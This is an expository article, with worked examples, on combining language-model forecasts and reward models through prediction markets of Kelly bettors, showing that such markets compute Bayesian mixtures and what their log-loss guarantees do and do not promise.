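# Markets of Kelly-betting models as a way to combine AI hypotheses and reward models

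## Bets, prices and the problem of combining models

A prediction market of models combines the forecasts of several AI models into one. Each model starts with a sum of money, usually play money in a ledger, and bets against the others on questions whose answers come out later. The price at which the bets balance is the joint forecast. A model that bets well has more money for the next question, and so more influence on the price. In the best-understood version, every model sizes its bets by the Kelly rule, which Kelly (1956) derived in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* for a gambler with a private wire. Under that rule, the price equals the forecast of a Bayesian reasoner who treats the models as rival hypotheses, and each model's share of the money changes as the reasoner's confidence in it would.

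Three language models asked for the chance that a central bank cuts interest rates next month may answer 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, but whoever acts on the forecast needs one number. Developers have the same problem with reward models, which score other models' answers. A reward model learns to do this from pairs of answers in which human raters preferred one to the other, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes. Developers use the score to pick the best of several answers or, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, as the reward in further training.

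The usual ways to combine models are to average their numbers, take a vote, or fit a weight for each model on past questions with known answers. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) points out that a plain vote counts a poor model as much as a good one.

Averaging has the same weakness, and recent results for it are fairly bad. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, put 94 yes-or-no questions to 15 language models. All the questions resolved after the newest model's training data ended. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over the questions, so lower is better. The plain average of the models scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 0.5 to everything. The models had no access to search, which may explain part of this. A logistic regression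 with a fitted weight for each model reached 0.241, slightly better than 0.25.

Fitted weights also beat plain averages in a larger comparison. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, formed 1,121 pairs from 70 language-model forecasters and checked how often a pair matched or beat a model stronger than either member. Pairs did so 28 percent of the time with fitted weights and 6 percent with a plain average. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used AI judges' scores as the reward for training a small model to answer medical questions. The model scored 0.307 on a medical benchmark when trained on the average of two judges' scores, compared with 0.296 and 0.338 when trained on each judge alone. Training on the average beat training on the better judge alone only when the researchers also discarded the roughly 5 percent of answers on which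 the two judges disagreed most.

So the weights matter, and a market is one way to set them. Peng and colleagues fit their weights once and then keep them fixed, whereas in a market the weights are the models' bank balances, which change after every question. One drawback is that a market of Kelly bettors cannot give a model a negative weight, because no model's balance can fall below zero. Nine of the fifteen weights in Douven's regression were negative, so the regression lowered its forecast when those models raised their probabilities.

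### Contracts and prices

The market trades contracts that pay 1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the event is the rate cut and the contract costs 0.50. Someone who puts the chance of a cut at 0.80 will buy, because they expect the contract to pay 0.80 on average. Someone who puts it at 0.40 will sell. The seller collects 0.50 now and owes 1 if the cut happens, so they risk 0.50, just as if they had bought a "no cut" contract at 0.50. People read the price as the market's probability because only someone whose own probability equals the price has no reason to buy or sell.

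For prices to behave like probabilities, the prices of all possible outcomes must also sum to 1. If "cut" and "no cut" together cost 0.95, anyone can buy both and collect a sure 1. Storkey (2011), in *Machine Learning Markets*, assumes that traders take such riskless profits until none remain, which forces the prices to sum to 1.

Each contract needs a buyer and a seller, so the market clears only at a price where the number of contracts ordered equals the number offered. A trader is any model that holds money and bets according to its own probabilities. In a market with two traders, each has 100 dollars, and one gives the cut a probability of 0.80 while the other gives it 0.40. At a price of 0.50, the first trader orders 120 contracts and the second offers 40. That leaves 80 contracts without a seller, so the price rises. As it rises, the first trader orders fewer contracts and the second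 offers more, until the market clears at 0.60, where the first buys 83 contracts from the second. The bet ends at settlement, when the bank announces its decision and the winners collect.

### Scoring and mixing forecasts

Judging the market's price requires a penalty for bad forecasts. The penalty that fits Kelly betting is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Using the natural logarithm, which measures loss in nats, a forecast of 0.80 for rain has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. If a forecast gives zero probability to something that then happens, the loss is infinite, and this harsh penalty has consequences for betting. The total log loss over a run of forecasts equals the log loss of the single probability that the forecaster gave to the entire run, which is convenient.

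Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes. A forecaster that believes an event has a probability of 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.61 if it reports 0.7, 0.69 if it reports 0.5, and 0.76 if it reports 0.9. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. Under it, the same forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if it reports 1.0, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

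Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. They credit McCarthy with first stating the general condition clearly, in 1956. The Brier score is proper too, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. A market that does well on log loss therefore will not necessarily come first on Brier score.

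A Bayesian mixture is the average of several hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the current credence in each. Suppose one hypothesis gives a coin a 60 percent chance of heads and another gives it 10 percent, with equal credence in both. The mixture then gives heads a 35 percent chance. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies each credence by the probability that hypothesis gave to heads, then rescales the credences to sum to 1. The credences become 6/7 and 1/7, and the mixture gives the next toss about a 53 percent chance of heads.

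A weighted average with fixed weights has a similar formula but lacks this second step. *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for getting probabilities out of language models, describes both approaches. Its fixed pool gives two component models weights of 0.8 and 0.2 when it uses one language model, and equal weights when it uses a larger one. Its Bayesian version sets each component's weight approximately in proportion to the prior credence in that component times the probability it gave to the evidence, because the exact calculation takes too much computation.

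### The Kelly rule

To work out how much a trader should stake, suppose it has wealth W and assigns probability p to an event, and a contract on that event has a price q below p. The trader is a price taker, meaning it treats q as unaffected by its own bet. It stakes a fraction f of its wealth, which buys fW/q contracts. It ends with W(1 − f + f/q) if the event happens and W(1 − f) if it doesn't.

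The Kelly rule chooses the f that makes the expected logarithm of final wealth as large as possible. Leaving out the constant ln W, the quantity to maximise is

p ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Its slope in f is zero when

p(1 − q) / (q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f).

Multiply out, collect the terms in f, and what remains is f(1 − q) = p(1 − q) − q(1 − p), whose right-hand side is just p − q. Hence

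f = (p − q) / (1 − q).

The logarithm is concave, so this is a maximum. The stake is the trader's probability p minus the price q, divided by 1 − q. When p is below q, the trader takes the other side and stakes (q − p)/q.

The orders in the rate-cut market come from this formula. At a price of 0.50, the trader who believes 0.80 stakes 60 of its 100 dollars and buys 120 contracts, while the trader who believes 0.40 stakes 20 dollars on the other side and buys 40. At 0.60 they stake 50 and 33 dollars, and each buys 83 contracts, so the market clears. This price is also the plain average of their beliefs. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that when traders have unequal wealth, the clearing price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth.

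If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a contract on heads costs 0.50, the formula gives a stake of 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent of the trader's wealth. A trader with 100 dollars stakes 20 and ends the round with 120 or 80. Garrabrant's November 2022 blog post *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* gets the same figure without calculus. The trader divides the 100 dollars according to belief, with 60 on heads and 40 on tails. At even odds, 40 dollars on each side cancel, leaving 20 dollars on heads.

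Staking everything on each toss would make average wealth grow faster, by 20 percent a toss against 4 percent under the Kelly rule. After ten tosses the average would be 619 dollars. But a single tail loses all the trader's money, so the trader has a 0.6 percent chance of holding 102,400 dollars and a 99.4 percent chance of holding nothing. As Kelly observed, a gambler who keeps staking everything indefinitely goes broke with probability one.

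*The Kelly Criterion*, a page on Stanford's website, poses the puzzle with 300 coin tosses and a starting sum of 100 dollars. If heads comes up 180 times, the expected number, the stakes give the following results.

| Stake on heads each toss | Wealth after 300 tosses (dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1 dollar, always | 160 |
| 10 percent of wealth | about 9,100 |
| 20 percent (the Kelly stake) | about 42,000 |
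| 40 percent | 48 |
| everything | 0 |

In the 40 percent row, the trader has a real edge and wins three tosses in five, but still loses half its money because it stakes twice the Kelly amount. Staking half the Kelly amount slows growth but is far less dangerous. A trader that overrates its own knowledge will stake too much even when it follows the Kelly formula, and this causes most of the harm in Kelly betting.

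Kelly used the logarithm because a gambler who reinvests his winnings multiplies his wealth from round to round. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. He wrote that the choice had nothing to do with how the gambler values money, so the same reasoning can apply to models, which don't value money. As a counterexample, he described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week and never reinvest, and who should therefore bet on whatever has the highest expected return. Kelly's reason for the rule applies to a market of models if its designer lets balances carry over from question to question, but not if the designer resets every balance to 100 each morning. Kelly also acknowledged that his proof only covers rivals who divide their money in some other fixed way, and he left open the comparison with strategies that change over time.

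### Where the idea came from

Bernoulli proposed maximising expected log wealth centuries before Kelly, according to the Stanford page. Kelly linked the idea to information theory. In his example, a gambler hears the results of baseball games over a noisy wire while bookmakers still take bets at the original odds. The fastest rate at which the gambler's capital can grow equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, in Claude Shannon's sense. If the teams are evenly matched and the wire is right 60 percent of the time, it carries 0.029 bits a game, enough to double the gambler's money about every 34 games.

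Kelly studied a single gambler facing posted odds. Beygelzimer and colleagues credit the economist Rubinstein with the price formula for a market of traders whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Machine learning researchers turned to markets around 2010, when Lay and Barbu combined classifiers (models that sort cases into categories) through an artificial prediction market whose traders followed fixed betting functions. Storkey gave the traders utility functions instead and showed that logarithmic utility yields a wealth-weighted mean of their beliefs, while other utilities yield other ways of combining models. He left learning over time to future work. Beygelzimer and colleagues took it up the following year and proved that traders' wealth updates by Bayes' rule and that the market's total log loss stays close to that of its best trader.

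Writers on AI alignment later applied the result in reverse. If a market of Kelly bettors behaves like a Bayesian reasoner, then a Bayesian reasoner can be pictured as a market of hypotheses. In an example from Garrabrant's post, two people with 100 dollars each bet at even odds on a coin flip. One believes the chance of heads is 60 percent and stakes 20 dollars on heads, while the other believes it is 10 percent and stakes 80 dollars on tails. The coin lands heads, leaving them with 120 and 20 dollars. This six-to-one ratio is the same one Bayes' rule gives for the two hypotheses.

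The latest work uses the bets to judge forecasters. In an example from *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026), two forecasters with 50 dollars each bet against each other as a game goes on and their probabilities change. By the end, one has lost 9.45 dollars to the other, and the paper uses this sum to judge whose forecasts were better.

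## Why a market of log-utility traders computes a Bayesian mixture

Log-utility traders bet by the Kelly rule. In a market of such traders, the price is the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities, and their wealth updates by Bayes' rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove both facts using only school algebra.

### The clearing price

Trader i holds a share w_i of all the money in the market and gives the event a probability p_i. The shares add up to 1. A "yes" contract costs q, which is unknown, and a "no" contract costs 1 − q. By the Kelly formula, a trader whose p_i is above q stakes w_i(p_i − q)/(1 − q) on "yes", and a trader whose p_i is below q stakes w_i(q − p_i)/q on "no".

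Beygelzimer and colleagues find the market price by requiring the market to pay out exactly what it takes in. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Kets, Pennock and colleagues, describes an exchange that works this way. For each contract at price q, the buyer pays q, the seller pays 1 − q, and the exchange pays the total of 1 to whichever of them turns out to be right.

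Suppose the event happens. Every dollar on "yes" then earns a profit of (1 − q)/q, and the money for that profit can only come from the stakes on "no". Writing Σ for a sum over traders, this means

(1 − q)/q × Σ_yes w_i(p_i − q)/(1 − q) = Σ_no w_i(q − p_i)/q.

On the left, 1 − q cancels. Multiplying both sides by q leaves

Σ_yes w_i(p_i − q) = Σ_no w_i(q − p_i).

Now move the right-hand side over to the left. Its terms change sign and take the same form as the others, so a single sum over all traders remains:

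Σ w_i(p_i − q) = 0.

Because the shares add up to 1, Σ w_i q is simply q, and therefore

q = Σ w_i p_i.

Starting from the case where the event fails to happen gives the same price.

The same condition can be derived more quickly from the traders' orders. If we divide each trader's stake by the price of the contract it buys, and count "no" contracts as negative, buyers and sellers have the same formula, and trader i orders w_i(p_i − q)/(q(1 − q)) contracts. The orders must sum to zero and the denominator is the same for everyone, so the numerators must sum to zero. The formula also shows that only one price clears this market. With other kinds of traders, more than one price can clear it. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) gives an example in which two traders with quadratic utility have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the market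 clears at 0.235, 0.5 and 0.764.

If the three language models that gave a rate cut chances of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 hold 500, 300 and 200 dollars, the price is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.665. This is below the plain average of 0.717 because the model with the lowest forecast has the most money. At that price, the 0.55 model stakes 86 dollars on "no", while the other two stake 31 and 140 dollars on "yes", so each side holds 258 contracts.

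### The wealth update

The second half of the result concerns what each trader holds after settlement. A buyer stakes a fraction (p_i − q)/(1 − q) of its wealth. If the event happens, it gets that stake back with a profit of (1 − q)/q per dollar, so its share becomes

w_i(1 + (p_i − q)/q) = w_i p_i/q.

If the event doesn't happen, the stake is gone, which leaves

w_i(1 − (p_i − q)/(1 − q)) = w_i(1 − p_i)/(1 − q).

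A seller stakes (q − p_i)/q of its wealth. If the event happens, the seller loses the stake and keeps w_i(1 − (q − p_i)/q), which is again w_i p_i/q. If it doesn't, the seller earns q/(1 − q) per dollar staked and ends with w_i(1 + (q − p_i)/(1 − q)), which is again w_i(1 − p_i)/(1 − q). So whichever side a trader took, its share of the wealth is multiplied by p_i/q if the event happens and by (1 − p_i)/(1 − q) if it doesn't.

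Bayes' rule has the same terms in the same places. The last column follows the 0.90 model through a rate cut.

| In the market | In Bayes' rule | The 0.90 model |
|---|---|---|
| Share before the bet, w_i | Prior credence in hypothesis i | 0.200 |
| Trader's probability, p_i | Probability of the event if i is true | 0.900 |
| Price, q = Σ w_i p_i | Overall probability of the event | 0.665 |
| Share after the event, w_i p_i/q | Posterior credence in i | 0.271 |
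| Share if the event fails, w_i(1 − p_i)/(1 − q) | Posterior credence in i | 0.060 |

After a rate cut, the three models hold 413.5, 315.8 and 270.7 dollars. If the bank had left rates alone, they would hold 671.6, 268.7 and 59.7 dollars. *Combinatorial Modelling and Learning with Prediction Markets* (2012) derives the same update in a machine-learning setting and equates a trader's final wealth with the posterior probability of that trader given the data.

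The blog post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* explains this cancelling with a picture. Every trader puts all its money on the table, a fraction p_i on "yes" and the rest on "no", which pays the same as the Kelly stake, as in Garrabrant's coin example. In the rate-cut market, 665 of the 1,000 dollars land on "yes" and 335 on "no". When the bank cuts, the traders with money on "yes" split the whole 1,000 dollars in proportion to what they put there. The 0.90 model put down 180 of the 665 dollars, so it collects 27.1 percent of the 1,000. A Bayesian does the same with credence, spreading each hypothesis's credence over the outcomes it predicts, deleting whatever lay on the outcomes that didn't occur, and rescaling the remainder to 1.

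A trader that is certain and wrong loses all its money, because it bet nothing on the outcome that occurred. With nothing left to bet, it can never recover. Likewise, a hypothesis with zero credence stays at zero under Bayes' rule. A model that rounds 0.997 up to 1 can lose its whole balance on one question. Designers can avoid this by keeping every reported probability slightly away from 0 and 1.

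Another consequence is that the price does not affect how the ratio of two traders' wealth changes. If the event happens, one trader's share is multiplied by p_i/q and another's by p_j/q, so the ratio between them is multiplied by p_i/p_j. This holds however the price is set, as long as both traders face the same one. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, build their analysis on these ratios because the price cancels. The cancellation also explains why money still moves according to Bayes' rule among the Kelly bettors when other traders in the market are not Kelly bettors, which Beygelzimer and colleagues report only as an observation from their simulations.

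We can check this with Garrabrant's two coin bettors, who start with 100 dollars each and believe the probability of heads is 60 and 10 percent. If they bet at even odds and the coin lands heads, they finish with 120 and 20 dollars. If they bet only with each other, the price of heads is 0.35, and they finish with 171.43 and 28.57 dollars after heads. The ratio of their wealth is six to one in both cases.

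### Grouping bettors

The same two people show that a group of Kelly bettors can replace a single one. Suppose a bookmaker offers bets on either side of the coin at even odds, and a woman with 200 dollars joins them. She knows what the other two think and considers them equally likely to be right, so her probability of heads is 35 percent.

She bets 130 dollars on tails and 70 on heads, a net bet of 60 on tails. One member of the pair bets 80 on tails and the other bets 20 on heads, which is also a net bet of 60 on tails. The coin lands heads, so she ends with 140 dollars, and the pair end with 20 and 120, also 140 in total.

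Before the second flip, she updates by Bayes' rule, which raises her probability of heads to 37/70, or about 53 percent. She now puts 74 dollars on heads and 66 on tails, a net bet of 8 dollars on heads. The other two bet the same fractions of their wealth as before, but their wealth has changed.

| | Wealth | First net bet | Wealth after heads | Second net bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent bettor | 100 | 20 on heads | 120 | 24 on heads |
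| 10 percent bettor | 100 | 80 on tails | 20 | 16 on tails |
| The pair together | 200 | 60 on tails | 140 | 8 on heads |
| The woman with the mixture | 200 | 60 on tails | 140 | 8 on heads |

If the second flip lands tails, she has 132 dollars and the pair together still have the same amount. This depends on her updating after the first flip. Had she stayed at 35 percent, she would have put 42 dollars on tails at the second flip while the pair put 8 on heads. The pair's combined bet adjusts without either of them updating, because the loser of the first bet has less money to bet with.

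The general proof takes one line. Let a group's members hold a total share W, and let P be the average of their probabilities weighted by wealth. Their combined order is

Σ w_i(p_i − q)/(q(1 − q)) = W(P − q)/(q(1 − q)),

which is the order of a single Kelly bettor with share W and probability P. This holds at every price, including prices the group had no part in setting. After settlement the members' shares have moved by Bayes' rule, so the group bets the next round as a single bettor would who had updated on the outcome.

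Most ways of betting lack this property. If everyone instead staked all their money on the side they thought more likely, the woman would put 200 dollars on tails, while the pair would put 100 on each side, for a net bet of zero. It would then matter a great deal whether bettors were counted as one or two.

Because of grouping, the designer can enter an ensemble as one trader with its members' pooled money or enter each member separately, and the price is the same. Splitting a model into ten accounts that share its original balance also gives it no extra influence. But if the designer gives every new account the same starting sum, ten copies of a model get ten times the money, just as a Bayesian who listed one hypothesis ten times would give it ten times the prior.

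### A hundred stubborn traders

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated the market. They gave 100 Kelly bettors equal wealth and assigned each a fixed probability for an event, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The traders then bet over 150 rounds, and the event had a one-half chance of happening in each round. The price stayed very close to the fraction of rounds so far in which the event had happened. Since the traders' probabilities were fixed, the price adjusted only because money moved between them.

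After 15 rounds, the event had happened 10 times. The wealth update had therefore multiplied the money of a trader with probability p by p ten times and by 1 − p five times, and divided it by prices that were the same for every trader. This makes the trader's wealth proportional to p^10(1 − p)^5, which is the shape of a Beta(11, 6) distribution. This distribution is what a Bayesian would believe about the event's chance after seeing 10 successes in 15 trials, having started with every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. The simulated traders' wealth, plotted against their probabilities, fell almost exactly on this curve. An earlier version of the paper shows a run with 3 successes in 15, where wealth followed the matching Beta(4, 13).

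The curve peaks at two thirds, where a trader has about 3.4 times its starting money, compared with 1.5 times at one half and 0.17 times at 0.9. The curve's average, 11/17 or about 0.65, is roughly the price for the sixteenth round. The order of the successes does not matter because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

The true chance was one half, so after 15 observations the market had given the most money to traders who were wrong but lucky. A Bayesian with the same evidence would have been equally misled. Wealth in such a market is a posterior credence, and it is as uncertain as a posterior should be after that many observations. The researchers programmed the traders to obey the theorem's assumptions, so the close fit is a check on the algebra, not evidence that real models would bet like this.

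### More than two outcomes, and questions chosen later

Many questions have more than two possible answers. For example, a software patch written by an AI system may be correct, may be wrong but still pass the project's tests, or may fail them. For such questions, the market sells a separate contract on each outcome j at a price q_j, and the prices add up to 1.

Suppose trader i puts a fraction b_j of its wealth w_i on outcome j at price q_j, so that it has w_i b_j/q_j if that outcome occurs. Its expected log wealth is Σ p_ij ln b_j, where p_ij is its probability for outcome j, plus terms in w_i and the prices, which it can't affect. At the best division, moving a cent from one outcome to another gains nothing, so p_ij/b_j must be the same for every outcome. Since the fractions and the probabilities both sum to 1, b_j must equal p_ij. The trader should therefore "bet its beliefs", as Easley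 and colleagues put it, whatever the prices are. Holding some cash back is the same as buying equal numbers of every contract, so the rule covers that too.

Holders of contracts on the winning outcome receive all the money in the market. The money staked on outcome j must therefore be a fraction q_j of the total, which gives q_j = Σ w_i p_ij, and a trader's share after outcome j is w_i p_ij/q_j. Both are the two-outcome results with an extra subscript. They extend to continuous outcomes, such as the point where a dart lands on a board. The price of any region is then the wealth-weighted average of the probabilities that traders give it.

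Suppose two models with equal wealth bet on the patch.

| | Model A | Model B | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, but passes the tests | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fails the tests | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The developers run the tests and the patch passes. Nobody yet knows whether it is correct, so the bets cannot settle in full, but the market can still pay traders what their contracts are now worth at its own prices. Given a pass, a "correct" contract is worth 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and a "wrong, but passes" contract is worth one third. With the total money set at 1, model A holds 0.75 of the first kind and 0.25 of the second, worth 0.583 in total. If the market had only taken bets on whether the patch would pass, model A would have assigned a probability of 0.7 and model B 0.5, the price would have been 0.6, and A's share would also have been 0.5 × 0.7/0.6, or 0.583.

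More generally, if traders learn only that the outcome lies in some set E, a trader who started with wealth w_i and gave E the probability P_i(E) finishes with w_i P_i(E)/Q(E), where Q(E) is the market's price for E. So a Kelly bettor doesn't need to know in advance which question about the outcome will be settled. Spreading its money over the detailed possibilities is also the best bet on whichever coarser question gets answered.

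Bets can also settle in stages. If a reviewer later finds that the patch was wrong, model A's share falls from 0.583 to 0.25, the same share it would have had if the reviewer's finding had come first. If no reviewer ever looks, model A keeps the money it made from the tests, even though model B was more accurate about this patch. The market's calculation is still correct given the evidence available, but that evidence was poor.

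*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* also extends the price formula to traders who change their minds while their bets are still open. It values each trader's cash and contracts at the current price and treats the total as the trader's wealth. In its basketball example, Bob gives the home team an 80 percent chance, Alice gives it 50 percent, and with 50 dollars each they trade at 0.65. After the first quarter, Bob lowers his estimate to 50 percent. At the new price of 0.50, his holdings are worth 45 dollars and Alice's are worth 55, which the paper interprets as Bob's credibility dropping to 45 percent. That goes further than the theorem. Bob's 45 dollars is a sensible running valuation but not quite a posterior, because Bayes' rule would need the probability that each trader had given to the events of the first quarter, and neither stated one.

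### The assumptions

The proofs rest on six assumptions, each of which enters at a particular step.

1. Traders have log utility. The stake formula needs this, and so does the neat form of the orders, in which every trader's order is proportional to its wealth times p_i − q. He and Treich prove that when traders have equal wealth and the same utility function, the price equals their average probability for every possible set of beliefs only if that function is the logarithm. Staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, the same for everyone, leaves the first price unchanged but moves too little money afterwards. The logarithm must also be of everything the trader stands to gain or lose. He and Treich work out what happens when traders have an outside interest in the event. By their formula, if traders with 100 dollars each hold an average belief of 0.60, and each will receive 50 dollars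 from elsewhere if the event happens, the price is 0.50, because they bet against the event as insurance.

2. Traders are price takers. This enters in the same step, where the trader maximises over its stake while holding q fixed. Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, build it into their definition of equilibrium: each trader's stake is the best one at the clearing price, ignoring the stake's own effect on that price. A trader with half the money in the market would do better to notice that its buying pushes the price up, and to buy less.

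3. Traders don't learn from the price. The derivation solves for q with every p_i fixed, and if the p_i move as q moves, the solution is no longer an average of the traders' original beliefs. This is an odd thing to ask of a sensible trader. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that among fully rational traders the price would be at least as informative as anyone's own opinion, so nobody should bet at all. They also mention an online sports-forecasting contest in which the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7 percent of the participants.

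4. Anyone can bet on either side without a fee. The proof uses this when it lets sellers buy "no" at exactly 1 − q, and the picture of the two piles depends on it completely. Suppose a bookmaker pays winners only 95 cents for each dollar staked at nominally even odds. The 60 percent bettor then stakes 17.9 of their 100 dollars instead of 20. Someone at 51 percent, who would have staked 2 dollars, stakes nothing and drops out of the price.

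5. Settlement is reliable. The price theorem only needs traders to expect correct payment, since they place their orders beforehand. The wealth update needs the payment itself to be correct, because it multiplies shares by p_i/q or by (1 − p_i)/(1 − q) according to what the settlement reports. A wrong report applies the wrong factor, and the error carries over into the weights for every later question.

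6. No money enters or leaves. The first proof of the price theorem uses this when it sets the payout equal to the money paid in. The wealth update uses it too: the new shares w_i p_i/q add up to 1 only because the winners' gains are the losers' losses. The condition is looser than it sounds. As Easley and colleagues note, the total amount of money has no effect on relative wealth, so a designer can double every balance overnight without harm. Topping up one bankrupt model is a different matter, since it raises the credence in that model by hand, with no evidence behind the change.

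## What the guarantee promises when the models are wrong or the world changes

The market's log loss has a limit that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if no trader is right. This guarantee matters because language models and reward models are all wrong somewhere, and the usual case for learning by Bayes' rule assumes that one of the hypotheses on the list is true.

### The bound and its proof

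Beygelzimer and colleagues derive the limit from the fact that no trader can hold more than all the money. Write L for the market's total log loss over a run of questions, L_i for trader i's total, and w_i for the trader's starting share. Over the whole run, the wealth update multiplies this share by the trader's probabilities for what happened, whose product is e^(−L_i), and divides it by the prices, whose product is e^(−L). The trader finishes with a share of

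w_i e^(L − L_i).

A share can't exceed 1, and taking logarithms gives

L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

The bound does not require the outcomes to be random or the traders to be any good. It holds even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the price.

With 100 traders who start with equal balances, the market's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. That is 0.46 nats per question over ten questions, which is a lot, but only 0.0005 over 10,000. If ten of the traders are equally good, the limit falls to 2.3 nats, because their combined final share can't exceed 1. The limit grows slowly as a trader's starting share shrinks, and is only 13.8 nats for a trader that begins with a millionth of the money.

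By the same formula, the market's excess loss over trader i, L − L_i, is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of the trader's final share to its starting share. If a trader triples its share, the market has lost ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, more than that trader. The best trader's share can't shrink over the run, because the shares can't all shrink and the best trader's grows by the largest factor. The market therefore never loses less than its best trader. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, present this as the bad news about Bayesian mixtures, which come close to the best forecaster but never beat it.

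The guarantee allows the market to lose all 4.6 nats on a single question. Suppose 99 traders give an event practically no chance and the hundredth is nearly certain of it. The price is about 0.01, and if the event happens, the market loses the full amount. A dishonest trader might arrange this on purpose. Log loss gives the question the same weight whether it is about a lethal dose or a spelling mistake.

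A designer who cares about a penalty other than log loss can sometimes get a guarantee for that too. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) describes a forecasting algorithm, different from the Kelly market, that satisfies two limits at once. Its log loss is at most ln(2N) above the lowest among N experts, and its squared error is at most half of ln(2N) above the lowest. For 100 experts, the limits are 5.3 and 2.6.

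The bound also doesn't help if every trader is bad, since it only limits how much worse the market can do than the best of them. One precaution is to give 1 percent of the money to a trader that answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question. The market then can't lose more than 0.69 nats a question plus 4.6 nats overall, and the limit on its excess loss over each other trader rises by only 0.01 nats. The precaution is reasonable because the plain average of Douven's language models scored worse than a constant 0.5.

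### Picking one model or blending several

A bigger weakness is that the guarantee compares the market only with the best single trader, and a blend of traders can do better than that. Suppose a coin is fair, but trader A always gives heads an 80 percent chance and trader B always gives it 20 percent. Each has an average log loss of 0.92 nats per toss. An equal blend of the two would give heads a 50 percent chance and have a loss of 0.69 nats.

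The market starts at that blend but soon moves away from it. Every head multiplies A's wealth relative to B's by four, and every tail divides it by four. Once heads lead by ten, A has about a million times as much money as B. After 100 tosses, heads or tails typically lead by about ten, so the price is usually near 0.8 or 0.2. Over 1,000 tosses, the market loses about 900 nats on average, while the blend loses 693. The bound holds throughout, since the market's loss stays within 0.69 nats of the better trader's.

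*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) likewise notes that a Bayesian with two equally bad hypotheses can easily become convinced that one is much better. When one wrong hypothesis is slightly closer to the truth than the rest, the Bayesian settles on it. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes this as Bayesian averaging turning into model selection given enough data, even if no model is true.

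The usual alternative is stacking, which chooses the weights whose blend scores best on data the models haven't seen. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) reports that stacking often does better than Bayesian averaging when no single model clearly dominates. In *Bayesian Ensembling*, Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) adapt stacking to forecasts that arrive one at a time. They show that this is the same problem as choosing fixed proportions of stocks for a portfolio that is rebalanced to them every morning. In a market of models, this would mean learning what share of the money each model should hold and restoring those shares after each question. Their method beat online Bayesian averaging in every case they tested, including neural networks and forecasts of market volatility.

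A designer can also include blends in an ordinary Kelly market by adding a trader for each one. In the coin market, nine extra traders could bet according to blends of A and B in steps of 10 percent. If all 11 traders start with equal wealth, the market loses at most 2.4 nats more than the best of them. For ten models, the same grid has 92,378 blends, which raises the limit to only 11.4 nats but requires an account for each blend.

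*Soft-Bayes* (2019) avoids the grid by moving money more slowly, as if every trader staked the same small fraction of the Kelly amount. After T rounds, it loses at most 2√(TN ln N) + ln N more than the best fixed blend of N traders. For the coin market over 1,000 tosses, that is 75 nats, so its total loss can't exceed 768. This is much better than 900, but the limit on the excess grows with the square root of the number of rounds. By comparison, if A had been right, the ordinary market would have trailed A by at most 0.69 nats.

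*Price Probabilities* (Massari, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion from economics. It proves that when the wealth of log-utility traders keeps swinging like this, a market of more cautious traders, whose wealth shares move more slowly, can predict far better than Bayes' rule.

### Which traders survive

A trader in such a market can be a learner. Easley and colleagues study different kinds of learners that bet against each other over many rounds, with outcomes drawn independently from fixed probabilities. They measure each trader's regret against the best fixed division of money chosen with hindsight. If a coin landed heads 53 times in 100, that benchmark puts 53 percent of the money on heads.

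The benchmark is the same for every trader, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The logarithm of the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's equals its starting value plus the second trader's regret minus the first's. A trader survives, meaning its share of total wealth stays above some positive level forever, if and only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant.

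Even a trader that knows the true probabilities has some regret, because a strategy chosen in hindsight can fit chance variation in the outcomes as well as the underlying pattern. With two outcomes, this trader's expected total regret is about half a nat. A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth trails this trader by at most the logarithm of 1 over the prior probability it gave the truth. The Bayesian therefore survives, because its expected regret stays below a constant.

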